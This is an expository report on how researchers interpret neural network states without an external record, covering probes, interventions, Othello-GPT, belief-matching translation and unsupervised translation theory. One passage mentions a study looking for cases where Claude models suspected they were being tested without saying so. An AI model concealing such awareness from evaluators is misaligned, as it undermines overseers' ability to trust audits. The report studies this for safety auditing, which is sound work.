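# Interpreting neural networks when no external referent is available

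## What a grounding signal is and what is lost without it

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them. Its firmest results come from cases where researchers can compare those numbers with something outside the network, such as the photograph it has just processed or the position in a board game. Most of a language model's internal states can't be checked this way. A model may represent something like a suspicion, a plan or an abstract theme, with nothing outside the network to compare it with. Companies have nevertheless begun to use readings of such states when they audit new models for safety, so it matters whether the readings can be right and how anyone would find out if they were wrong.

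A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of small units called neurons, which combine and transform them to produce new numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the strengths of the connections between neurons. It starts them at random values and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A chatbot writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and running the network again.

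An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Each list typically has thousands of entries. Researchers often treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, which lets them talk about directions in the space. A feature is a neuron or direction that they treat as one unit of meaning, such as "this text is in French" or "the speaker is angry".

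Researchers' standard tool for finding a chosen property is a probe, a simple function they train to predict the property from activations. To probe for French, a researcher collects texts in known languages, fits the function on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word.

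Researchers test whether a network uses a state by intervention: they change the state and observe how the output changes. They may switch a neuron off, or copy part of an activation from one run into another. For example, while a model processes "The capital of Germany is", a researcher could replace part of its activation with the same part from "The capital of France is". If the model then answers "Paris", that part evidently helps determine the answer.

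A grounding signal is an external record, such as a scene or a game state, that a researcher can compare with a network's internal state. It supplies the labels that a probe needs. For Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, the grounding signal is the board, which anyone can reconstruct by replaying the moves. A state's referent is the thing in the world that the state stands for. If a state represents where Paris is, the city is its referent, and a table of latitudes and longitudes is a grounding signal for it.

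Without a grounding signal, a researcher can still locate a state in a model, measure when it is active, change it and record what follows, but may not be able to say what it represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates the experimental identification of a state from its semantic interpretation. The paper is about states for which humans have no adequate concept, and whether real models contain any is an open question. But the same problem arises with ordinary concepts. A researcher who has no record of when a model took its user to be lying, for example, has no labels with which to train a probe for that judgment.

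### The model's problem and the researcher's problem

Philosophers already use "grounding" for a different difficulty, one that belongs to the model. A model trained only on text has never seen a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, borrow an image from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every look-up leads only to more symbols. They ask how the lists of numbers in such a model could be about anything. People have meant at least five things by grounding, on their count: a representation's link to things in the world, its link to the senses, its link to other words, the common ground between two speakers, and a link to a store of facts. They take the link to the world to be the one that matters, and argue that some language models have it. Training on images, they add, is neither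 necessary nor sufficient for it. (Whether they are right depends on one's theory of reference.)

The researcher's problem, having nothing in the world to compare a state with, can arise with or without the model's problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) fed colour descriptions to six models, five of which had trained on text alone. They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system of colour coordinates in which distances roughly match the differences that people see. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, agreement ranged from 0 to about 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling towards the output. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, had reported more favourable results for older models,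 with closer alignment in the larger ones. Both teams could measure the match because they had colour coordinates, even though the text-only models had never seen a colour.

The reverse case, in which the researcher lacks a referent, is harder, and it is the subject of this report. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) looks for cases where Claude models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so. The paper acknowledges that its measurements can't be checked against ground truth, the known correct answer, because the model's beliefs can't be observed. Training the model on photographs wouldn't help, since no photograph shows what the model believes.

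Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, build a similar division into a procedure for testing whether a system's symbols mean what people say they mean. They separate the system's own encoding, mechanisms and training history from what the auditor supplies, which is the intended meanings and a measure of distance from them. Two auditors with different standards can reach different results about the same unchanged system. A probe that the auditor trains counts as part of the measuring instrument. Agreement with the standard may show only that the system conforms to the auditor's assignment of meanings. Quigley and Maynard say their framework makes this objection visible but doesn't remove it.

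### The arrow that goes missing

A definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, makes it possible to say exactly where the researcher's trouble lies. A world model, in their sense, is an internal stand-in for the state of the world that produced the network's data. Their opening example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room. A camera acts as an observation function α, which turns the room into an image, the data X. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into an activation in a space Z, and the remainder, f₂, turns that into motor commands Y. Now suppose that a simple function g can read off from Z where the robot is on a floor plan. Call the floor plan M. There is also a way to get that position without the network, which is to walk into the room with a tape measure. This is the modelling function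 φ₁, and it runs straight from W to M. The network contains the world model M if the two routes from W to M agree:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Reading the right-hand side from right to left, we observe the room, run the first part of the network, and then apply g. In practice, Li and colleagues require only a good approximation.

Both φ₁ and g have to be simple. If any function were allowed, we could choose any g and define φ₁ as the result of the other route, so the equation would hold for every network and be uninformative. For g, "simple" often means linear, or just reading the value of one neuron. For φ₁, there is often no better criterion than "a person can understand it", which Li and colleagues admit is vague.

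Their main example is a neuron that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found in a network of 4,096 units. They had trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character), with no labels for sentiment. The neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on it alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all the units together. When the team fixed its value while the network generated text, the network produced mostly favourable reviews at 1 and mostly unfavourable ones at −1.

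| Part of the definition | In the sentiment example | Still available without W? |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | Reviewers and their emotions | No |
| α, observation | Writing and collecting the reviews | No, but its product X is in hand |
| X, data | The text of the reviews | Yes |
| f₁ and Z | The network's calculations and the activations they yield | Yes |
| g | Reading the value of one neuron | Yes |
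| M, the model | The writer's sentiment | Only as a number without a name |
| φ₁, from W to M | A person labelling the sentiment | No |

Imagine that the reviews were in a script nobody could read. A researcher could still run the network, find the neuron, see its values fall into two clumps and push it from one clump to the other. The arrow they could not check is φ₁. They would be free to choose a φ₁ that fitted, calling one clump "favourable" or "formal" or "written by women", which is very close to the triviality that the restriction to simple functions was there to exclude. (Even in the real case, people labelling sentiment from a text are judging the review and have no view into the reviewer's mind, so the grounding signal is something of a proxy.)

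Most of the other tests in the definition can be applied without W. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no comparably simple function could have read it directly from the data X, and *emergent* if none could read it from the output Y. It is *causal* if its value predicts some varying aspect of the output, including under intervention. Only their notion of a *local* world model requires W, since it allows the two routes to agree for some states of the world and not for others. A researcher without W can therefore gather a lot of good evidence that a state is real and important without getting any closer to knowing what it means.

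The "learned" condition is harder to meet than a good probe score suggests. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran published probing analyses with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together and involve no processing of the sentence. On a set of 39,585 places, these vectors explained 50 to 59% of the variation in geographic coordinates, compared with 88 to 91% for probes on the language model Llama-2. The language model therefore adds something, but more than half of what the probes found was already present in word associations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a linear world model, requiring most of the variation in the activations to line up with the property, whereas an ordinary linear probe only needs to be able to recover it.

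Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment neuron from the inputs to a sentiment classifier. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, so the rest of the network also carries plenty of information about sentiment. This doesn't show how much the network itself depends on the neuron when generating text, because they removed it only from the classifier's inputs. They also trained a fresh copy of the network and again found a strong sentiment neuron, but its sign was reversed, so values that had indicated praise now indicated complaint. This reversal was not an error. They could tell which sign indicated praise because they had labelled reviews.

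### Wet days and dry days

A smaller case shows what happens with no labels at all. Suppose a network predicts the next symbol in strings such as ABABBABA, where each symbol records one day's weather. One letter means wet and the other dry, but the researcher doesn't know which. Each day the symbol changes with probability 0.7, whichever symbol it is. To predict well, the network has to track the last symbol, and the researcher would have little trouble finding the state that stores it. A probe could read that state, and flipping it would flip the prediction.

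None of this shows which symbol means wet. The probability of a string of n days depends only on k, the number of times the symbol changes, and equals ½ × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. Exchanging all the As and Bs leaves k the same, so the new string is exactly as probable as the original. A particular network may well treat A and B slightly differently inside, but those differences come from accidents of training, like the sign of the sentiment neuron, and contain no information about the weather. Neither more data nor a closer look at the network would help.

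The symmetry breaks if A still changes to B with probability 0.7 but B changes to A with probability 0.4. Over a long record, changes from A to B must balance changes from B to A, so 0.7 times the share of A equals 0.4 times the share of B. A therefore makes up about 36% of days and B about 64%, and a record of about a hundred days will nearly always show which symbol is rarer. A reader who knows that dry days are more common in that place can label A "wet" and B "dry" without observing the weather.

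The labelling relied on an asymmetry in the strings and a fact about the world that the strings don't contain. From the asymmetry alone, the reader could conclude only that A is the rarer symbol. The fact can also be false. If the record came from a coast where it rains on most days, the reader would get both labels backwards, and nothing in the strings or the network would reveal the mistake. Independent confirmation is hard to find. B's longer runs (2.5 days on average, against 1.4 for A) fit the expectation that dry spells outlast wet ones, but they add no new evidence, because the more common symbol always has the longer runs in a two-symbol chain of this kind.

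Asymmetry combined with outside knowledge can therefore substitute for a referent, but this requires trusting that knowledge. A language model has far more structure than a two-symbol chain, and therefore many more asymmetries to use, but how much structure is needed before only one translation fits is a hard formal question.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing record. The closest to the weather example is matching the overall structure of one set of codes to that of another, without any examples known in advance to mean the same thing. Logic can also supply a constraint. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a state that tracks a model's judgement of truth should have opposite values for the two. A very common approach is to collect the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and describe what they have in common. Natural language autoencoders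 describe a whole activation in words, from which a second model must reconstruct it. Other methods interpret a state through the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Researchers also build test models whose contents they already know, so they can catch a method's mistakes before relying on it where nobody knows the answer.

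## Reading internal states when the researcher can see the world

Some researchers have had a full record of the world to compare with a network's internal states, either for a game or for facts such as where cities are. Their results are the standard for judging substitutes for such a record, but even these results fall well short of a complete translation of the internal states.

### Matching messages by belief

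Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained pairs of neural networks to cooperate by exchanging vectors (lists of numbers). In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to get through the same junction without colliding. The researchers didn't specify what the messages should contain. A network might send its car's coordinates at every step, or signal only when the car enters and leaves the junction, and a reader can't tell which from the 64 numbers in a message. The researchers also recorded close to 400 games between pairs of people, who sent each other more than 2,000 messages. They wanted a dictionary that would translate between the networks' vectors and the players' phrases.

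Andreas and colleagues counted a network's message, which is a vector, and an English phrase as translations of each other if both would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation. They needed this definition because translation software normally learns from sentences that people have already translated, and nobody knows both English and the network's code. Pairing the messages a person and a network send in the same situation wouldn't solve this, because the two messages may convey different information.

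Write s for the speaker's situation, c for what the listener can see and z for the message. A listener who knows how often a speaker sends z in each situation can work out, by Bayes' rule, how probable each situation is once z arrives:

p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σₛ′ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

This is the message's belief distribution. The score q for a proposed translation z′ is the expected divergence between the belief distributions of the two messages:

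q(z, z′) = E [ Σₛ p(s | z, c) log ( p(s | z, c) / p(s | z′, c) ) ]

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The expectation averages it over the circumstances in which speakers would use both messages. The best translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose a car is equally likely to come from the north or the south, and a vector leaves the listener 90% sure of north. People say "from the north" on 40% of northern approaches and 10% of southern ones, and "hello" on half of both. "From the north" therefore makes a listener 80% sure of north, while "hello" leaves the odds even. Their divergences from the belief the vector produces are about 0.04 and 0.37, so belief matching picks "from the north". A direct translator, which picks what people say most often in the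 situations where the network sends this vector, would pick "hello" (50% against 37%). Because belief matching compares the beliefs that messages produce, it can also find the right phrase when only a few players happen to drive the way the networks do.

There are far too many possible situations to add up in a real game, so Andreas and colleagues estimated q by sampling:

1. They drew a speaker's situation and a listener's view from the game's own distribution of world states, along with some alternative situations that would fit the same view.
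2. For each situation, they calculated how likely the network was to send the vector and how likely a person was to use the phrase. The first number came from the network's behaviour and the second from a model that they had fitted to the human transcripts.
3. They normalised these numbers over the true situation and its alternatives, which gave two beliefs, and took the divergence between them.
4. They averaged over many draws, giving more weight to situations where both messages were likely, and kept the phrase with the lowest average.

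The method pairs vectors with situations and phrases with situations, so it can link vectors to phrases without data that matches them directly. Neither belief can be calculated unless someone knows what situation the speaker was in for the draws in the first step, the network's behaviour in the second and the human transcripts.

Andreas and colleagues match beliefs, although a dictionary for cars only needs to make the cars behave properly. They justify this choice with an example about shapes. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes. The other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker has a large hexagon in mind, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. "Many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but "few" is the only word that guarantees the right lever. A translator designed only to produce the right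 action would choose "few", which is false and so a poor translation for anyone who wants to understand a network.

They also proved that the choice can lower the expected reward only by a limited amount. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that they depend only on what the two players see and what the listener does, and that the listener always takes the action with the best expected reward. Under these assumptions, if q is at most D, translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the probabilities the two beliefs give to any event differ, on average, by at most √(D/2). A listener with the translated belief can therefore undervalue the best action by up to that much and overvalue the action it takes by the same amount, for a total loss of at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D). At D = 0.02, the listener can lose at most 0.2.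 When D is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1, which is the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is only useful for close translations.

The driving-game translations were only partly accurate. Andreas and colleagues gave a listener a translated message and two situations, and scored how often it picked the speaker's actual situation. Random translations scored 0.50. Belief matching scored 0.57 from network to human and 0.61 from human to network, while direct translation scored 0.45 in both directions. Without translation, the human listener scored 0.77 with human messages and the network scored 0.85 with network messages. Measured as the gain over guessing, belief matching therefore kept between a quarter and a third of the information. The "human listener" was itself a model, which agreed with real people 77% of the time in this game. Belief matching did better in simpler games about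 colours and birds. In the colour game, a human listener did slightly better with translated network messages than with human ones.

### The same message in different scenes

Andreas and colleagues suggested that any network with an encoder and a decoder could be treated as a speaker and a listener, an idea that later reappeared in natural language autoencoders. Andreas and Klein (2017) immediately applied the idea in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*. Their encoder took in a scene of up to 20 objects, some of which were targets, and produced 64 numbers. Their decoder received those numbers and the objects, and had to identify the targets. They trained the pair without any language. For comparison, they had 4,170 descriptions that people had written for the same kind of task, each with a logical form, a formula that a computer can apply to any scene.

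Andreas and Klein tested whether a vector and a human description had the same meaning by applying both to new scenes. They fed the original vector to the decoder together with new objects, applied the description to the same objects, and recorded both sets of decisions over many scenes. The vector and the description had the same meaning if these decisions matched. Comparing them only on the original scene would not have been enough, because any two successful speakers pick out the same objects there. For example, if the targets are the only green objects and also the only triangles, "green" and "triangles" work equally well.

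| Comparison | Single objects | Whole scenes | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder and a literal rule (accept only exact copies of the original targets) | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Decoder and the human description | 92% | 63% | 35% |
| Negated vector and negated description | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| Vectors combined for "or" and the matching description | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| Vectors combined for "and" and the matching description | 90% | 56% | 37% |

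The human description predicted how the decoder treated 92% of objects, but only 35% of messages matched the description in every scene. For the other 65%, the description is a good approximation that fails in at least one scene. Testing fewer scenes would have missed more of these failures.

For negation, Andreas and Klein collected pairs of vectors whose tables matched a description and its opposite, such as "green" and "not green". They then looked for a single linear operation, the matrix N, that would map the first vector of every pair to the second. When they applied N to new vectors, the decoder's decisions matched the negated description for 97% of objects and 45% of full tables. The 45% is higher than the 35% above partly because they tested only vectors that already had a matching logical form. The 90% result for "and" is less impressive than it seems, since a literal rule already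 got 81% of the objects right.

This method gets its information about the world from scenes, and someone has to list the objects and their attributes before a computer can apply the human description. The choice of scenes also limits which meanings the researcher can tell apart. If every green object in the collection were a triangle and every triangle were green, "green" and "triangle" would produce the same table and count as synonyms.

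### The board that Othello-GPT never saw

The vectors in these games are messages from one network to another. Most activations in a language model are not messages in that sense, so Othello-GPT is a closer analogue to them. Players of Othello take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The training data represented each square as one of 60 arbitrary symbols and included no board, colours or rules.

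The trained network's top suggestion was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network tracked the board, they replayed the games and trained probes to predict the true contents of each square. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer brought the error down to 1.7%, compared with around 26% on an untrained network.

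They then tested whether the network used this information. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the change at each later layer, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned a response to those boards from examples, so this is strong evidence that the probe had found something the network uses to compute its predictions.

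Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this result came from labelling each square black, white or empty. When they labelled squares relative to the player whose turn it was, as mine, yours or empty, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. "Mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones, so working out whether a piece is black requires combining whose piece it is with whose turn it is, in a way that no weighted sum can. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board much more easily, by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation, with an average of 0.10 errors.

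Both teams had the same record of the game, but the first team still misdescribed the network's encoding because they labeled the record as a person watching the board would. A researcher looking for a model's suspicions has no such record to relabel and might never learn that the first labels were wrong.

The record also shows which square each symbol stands for, which can't be determined from the network alone. Every legal game of Othello turns into another legal game if the board is rotated by half a turn or reflected in either diagonal. If Li and colleagues hadn't known which symbol was which square, the move lists would have fitted four layouts of the board equally well, just as the weather strings fitted two readings of A and B.

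Most later work has confirmed that the network represents the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports between 90.8% and 99.5% accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels, depending on the layer, and finds that linear probes work even on a single-layer network. *MetaOthello* (2026) covers networks trained on several versions of the game with different rules. Linear probes recovered the board for each version, a little less accurately when one network played more than one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the now usual summary that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

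Late in the game, the network apparently uses some shortcut alongside its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board with the earliest layer at which the network's move predictions were right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the predictions often became right first, and this became more frequent towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in those late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the network was still using it. A shortcut may be enough at that stage because any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up.

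Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. If several different descriptions of the state can be read from a network's activations, a standard probe can't show which one the network relies on. To test this, they assign every board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network further on a small number of labelled games, and see how it labels the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that arrive at the same board, and often different labels to games that arrive at different boards. Networks trained on Othello did not do this reliably. They generalised according to the set of legal next moves, so they tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves alike.

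This finding doesn't overturn the intervention results, which concern the task the network was trained for. The two results could both hold if the network works out the board in its middle layers mostly to find the legal moves, and further training then builds on the moves. But the finding does weaken the natural reading of "Othello-GPT has a model of the board", which suggests that the network could use the model for other tasks.

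Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrust probes for other reasons. A probe can pick up accidental correlations, and 64 separate probes for 64 squares don't show how the squares fit together. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without specifying which activations corresponded. The similarity after mapping ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, depending on the pair of models. They call this "unsupervised grounding", which overstates the result, because the scores measure similarity between models, not between a model and a board. They compare the codes with the board only in plotted examples, where the square whose code is closest to that of the predicted move is its neighbour. Agreement between models is still useful evidence, and translation without paired examples depends on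 it, but two models could share a code that the researchers studying them had misread.

### Maps, dates and directions in language models

Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, but for models trained on ordinary text, the best available records are databases of facts. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through the Llama-2 models. They then trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the end of each name or headline. The labels came from sources such as New York City's public records and DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

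The probes were tested on names left out of their training data. Those for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 75% of the variation in the dates of headlines. For places within New York City, they explained only 36%. More complex probes barely improved on linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe, trained on thousands of coordinates, could then learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre, so the map would come from the probe's training labels rather than the model. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions fell nearer to its true position than its own prediction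 did, where chance is 50%. For the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% when countries were left out. The probes tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has a spatial layout of its own and that the probe memorises the conversion into latitude and longitude.

They also found single neurons that track time. They fixed one of these at various values while the model completed sentences giving the year a song, film or book was written. This changed the predicted decade in all three of their examples. The intervention shows that the model uses the neuron, but a table of dates led them to it and gave them a reason to call it a time neuron.

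Spatial relations in a sentence are harder to separate from the words that express them. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, wrote artificial sentences such as "The cup is above the table", each with a list of object positions, and ran them through a Llama 3.2 model. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the sentence names the relation, so a probe could be detecting the word "above". A better sign of a spatial code is that directions combine, so the code for "above and right" should be close to the sum of the codes for "above" and "right". The combined code and the sum differed by 6 degrees on average in a reduced space that they extracted for these relations, but by 67 degrees in the full activation space, so any such geometry accounts for a small part of the activation.

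Tehenan and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suspect that phrases of several words, such as "in front of", are harder to isolate, but "behind" is a single word, so this can't be the whole explanation. An answer also counted as a match whenever it contained the expected word, so a direction that only made the model more likely to say "left" would pass as easily as one that changed where the model represented the object.

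### What labels and word statistics can hide

A probe can detect only what someone has labelled. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe for which discs had just changed colour, and found that Othello-GPT represents this too. A network may contain any number of other features that nobody has thought to label. Labels also have biases. Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places comes from English Wikipedia and leans towards the English-speaking world, with an unusually large number of British railway stations.

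The second limit, which applies even when the labels are perfect, is that the pattern a probe finds may already exist in how words occur together. In that case, a successful probe is weak evidence of what the model has inferred. For example, people mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that if how often two words occur together depends mainly on how far apart their referents are in space or time, simple word-vector models will arrange cyclic times in a circle, historical dates along a curve and places on a curved sheet. A linear probe can then easily recover the coordinates. The proofs cover word-vector models, and experiments on larger language models agreed with the predictions.

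Barenholtz found that static word vectors recover more than half of what the probes on Llama-2 found about places. Most of the language model's advantage comes from placing them in the right country. Assigning every place the average position of its country explains 96% of the variation in coordinates, more than any Llama-2 probe did. Within countries, predictions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 correlate only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), although the word vectors do worse, at about 0.05. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse than always predicting the average position.

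Some of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. A vector for the word "Washington" mixes up a city, a state and a president. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These explained 79% of the variation in coordinates and 80% in year of death, compared with about 90% and 82% for the same Llama-2 model. The gap had almost disappeared for dates, but Llama-2 was still much more precise on places, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres against 2,450. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because each article is already about a single Washington.

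The words have this pattern because the world does, so a model that learns it has learned something true about geography. But the comparison with word vectors undermines the step from "a probe can read it" to "the model has built a map". It does not undermine the causal evidence, as Barenholtz says. Word vectors have no legal moves to change, so they offer no alternative explanation for the results of the Othello interventions, and they offer none for the time neuron either.

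The objection matters most for states that have no record. Barenholtz applied the same test to two published claims, that probes can read emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pain in 25 openly available models. For emotions, he used stories that another model had written under the original study's instruction never to name the emotion or use a synonym. Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, still picked the right emotion from twelve options 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. A story about grief contains words associated with grief even if it never names the emotion. For pain, word vectors separated painful situations from the main set of controls fairly well, but did much worse than the language models at telling pain from intense pleasure.

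Barenholtz recommends testing with cases where the wording suggests the wrong answer about the property, such as a place whose name suggests a different location. A researcher can find such places in an atlas. For an emotion or a suspicion, the researcher has to write the scenario and decide what it ought to evoke, and there is nothing to look up if the model's state differs.

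## Translating from structure alone, without paired examples

Researchers who can't compare a network's states with anything in the world can still compare them with one another. They can record which states are similar, which tend to occur together and which follow which. If the pattern is intricate enough, perhaps only one assignment of meanings will fit it. The weather strings had far too little structure for this, but a language has much more. Programs have learned to translate between English and French, and between Python and Java, with few or no translated examples.

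### Choosing a translator by plausibility

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation without paired examples should work for speakers nobody can question, such as sperm whales. They define a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical "mermaid" fluent in both languages would give. This definition makes clear what would count as an error, even though nobody can consult the mermaid.

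Their method needs a collection of source texts x₁ to xₘ, a set of candidate translators f_θ, and a prior ρ. The prior assigns each English text a probability, according to how plausible it is as something the source speakers would say. The method then picks the candidate whose translations are jointly the most plausible:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises ρ(f_θ(x₁)) × ρ(f_θ(x₂)) × … × ρ(f_θ(xₘ))

A language model can serve as the prior, perhaps with a prompt that describes the speakers, so that it doesn't expect whales to discuss smartphones. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 on two versions of a message, one in which the speaker had just returned from a reef and one in which the speaker had just returned from an ocean basin. GPT-3 gave both a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. When the next sentence mentioned a lot of sea turtles at the reef, the probability fell to about 10⁻²² for the first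 version and 10⁻²⁶ for the second. A translator could avoid this inconsistency by turning "reef" into "ocean basin" every time, but that would put the turtles in the deep ocean, and the probability was still only about 10⁻²⁵. The hope is that, over enough texts, every seriously wrong translator will produce improbable translations like these.

Their example with Welsh shows the reasoning in miniature. Suppose we have four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans that look like shrimp). We also have three Welsh ones: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. A reader who knows no Welsh can work as follows:

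1. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably correspond.
2. *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence. The only English animal that does so is the shark.
3. *Eog* is the only other animal that occurs with *siarc*, and salmon is the only other one that occurs with sharks.
4. *Bennog* occurs with *eog*. The remaining animal that occurs with salmon is herring.
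5. *Bwytaodd siarc eog* must mean that sharks eat salmon, because no English sentence has salmon eating sharks. Welsh therefore puts the verb first, then the eater, then the eaten.

There are 24 ways to assign the three Welsh animals to the four English ones, and with this word order only one turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. Finding it doesn't rely on the resemblance between *siarc* and "shark". The translation is roughly right, although *bwytaodd* actually means "ate", and the pattern contains no information about tense.

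The answer depends heavily on the sentence *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, in which a shark eats a shark. Without it, the Welsh sentences describe a simple chain where one animal eats a second and the second eats a third. Even a reader who knew the word order could then take the three animals to be sharks, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. The second reading gets every animal wrong, even though every translated sentence is true.

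Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general result for random networks of facts like these. In their model, each language has a graph whose nodes are things and whose arrows are facts, such as an arrow from sharks to salmon. With probability at least 99%, the share of source sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where

- n is the number of things in the English graph;
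- r is the number of things in the source graph, which correspond to some unknown subset of the n;
- d is the average number of facts per thing in the English graph;
- α, between 0 and 1, is the agreement between the graphs. For each possible fact about the shared things, the languages agree with probability α, and otherwise the source language includes the fact or not by independent chance;
- m is the number of source sentences that the researcher has collected.

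The second term comes from limited data, and collecting four times as many sentences halves it. The first term does not contain m, so it stays the same however much data the researcher collects. Once the sentences have covered every fact that the source speakers ever mention, new ones only repeat old facts. If those facts fit two readings, as the simple food chain does, they will go on fitting both. The only ways to shrink this term are to have more facts per thing or more agreement between the languages. Since α is squared, a language with half the agreement needs four times as many facts per thing. (The formal version of the theorem has the average number of facts per thing in the source graph where this one has d. The two are about the same when r is close to n.)

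This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret a large neural network, because it means that a complex code can be easier to translate than a simple one. But the theorem is more useful for showing which factors matter than for guaranteeing accuracy. For a language with 100,000 things, about 10,000 facts for each and an agreement of 0.5, where both graphs cover the same things, the formal version guarantees only an error below about 36%, even with unlimited data. Goldwasser and colleagues also ran simulations with nine source nodes and ten English ones, and translation was again more accurate for richer source languages.

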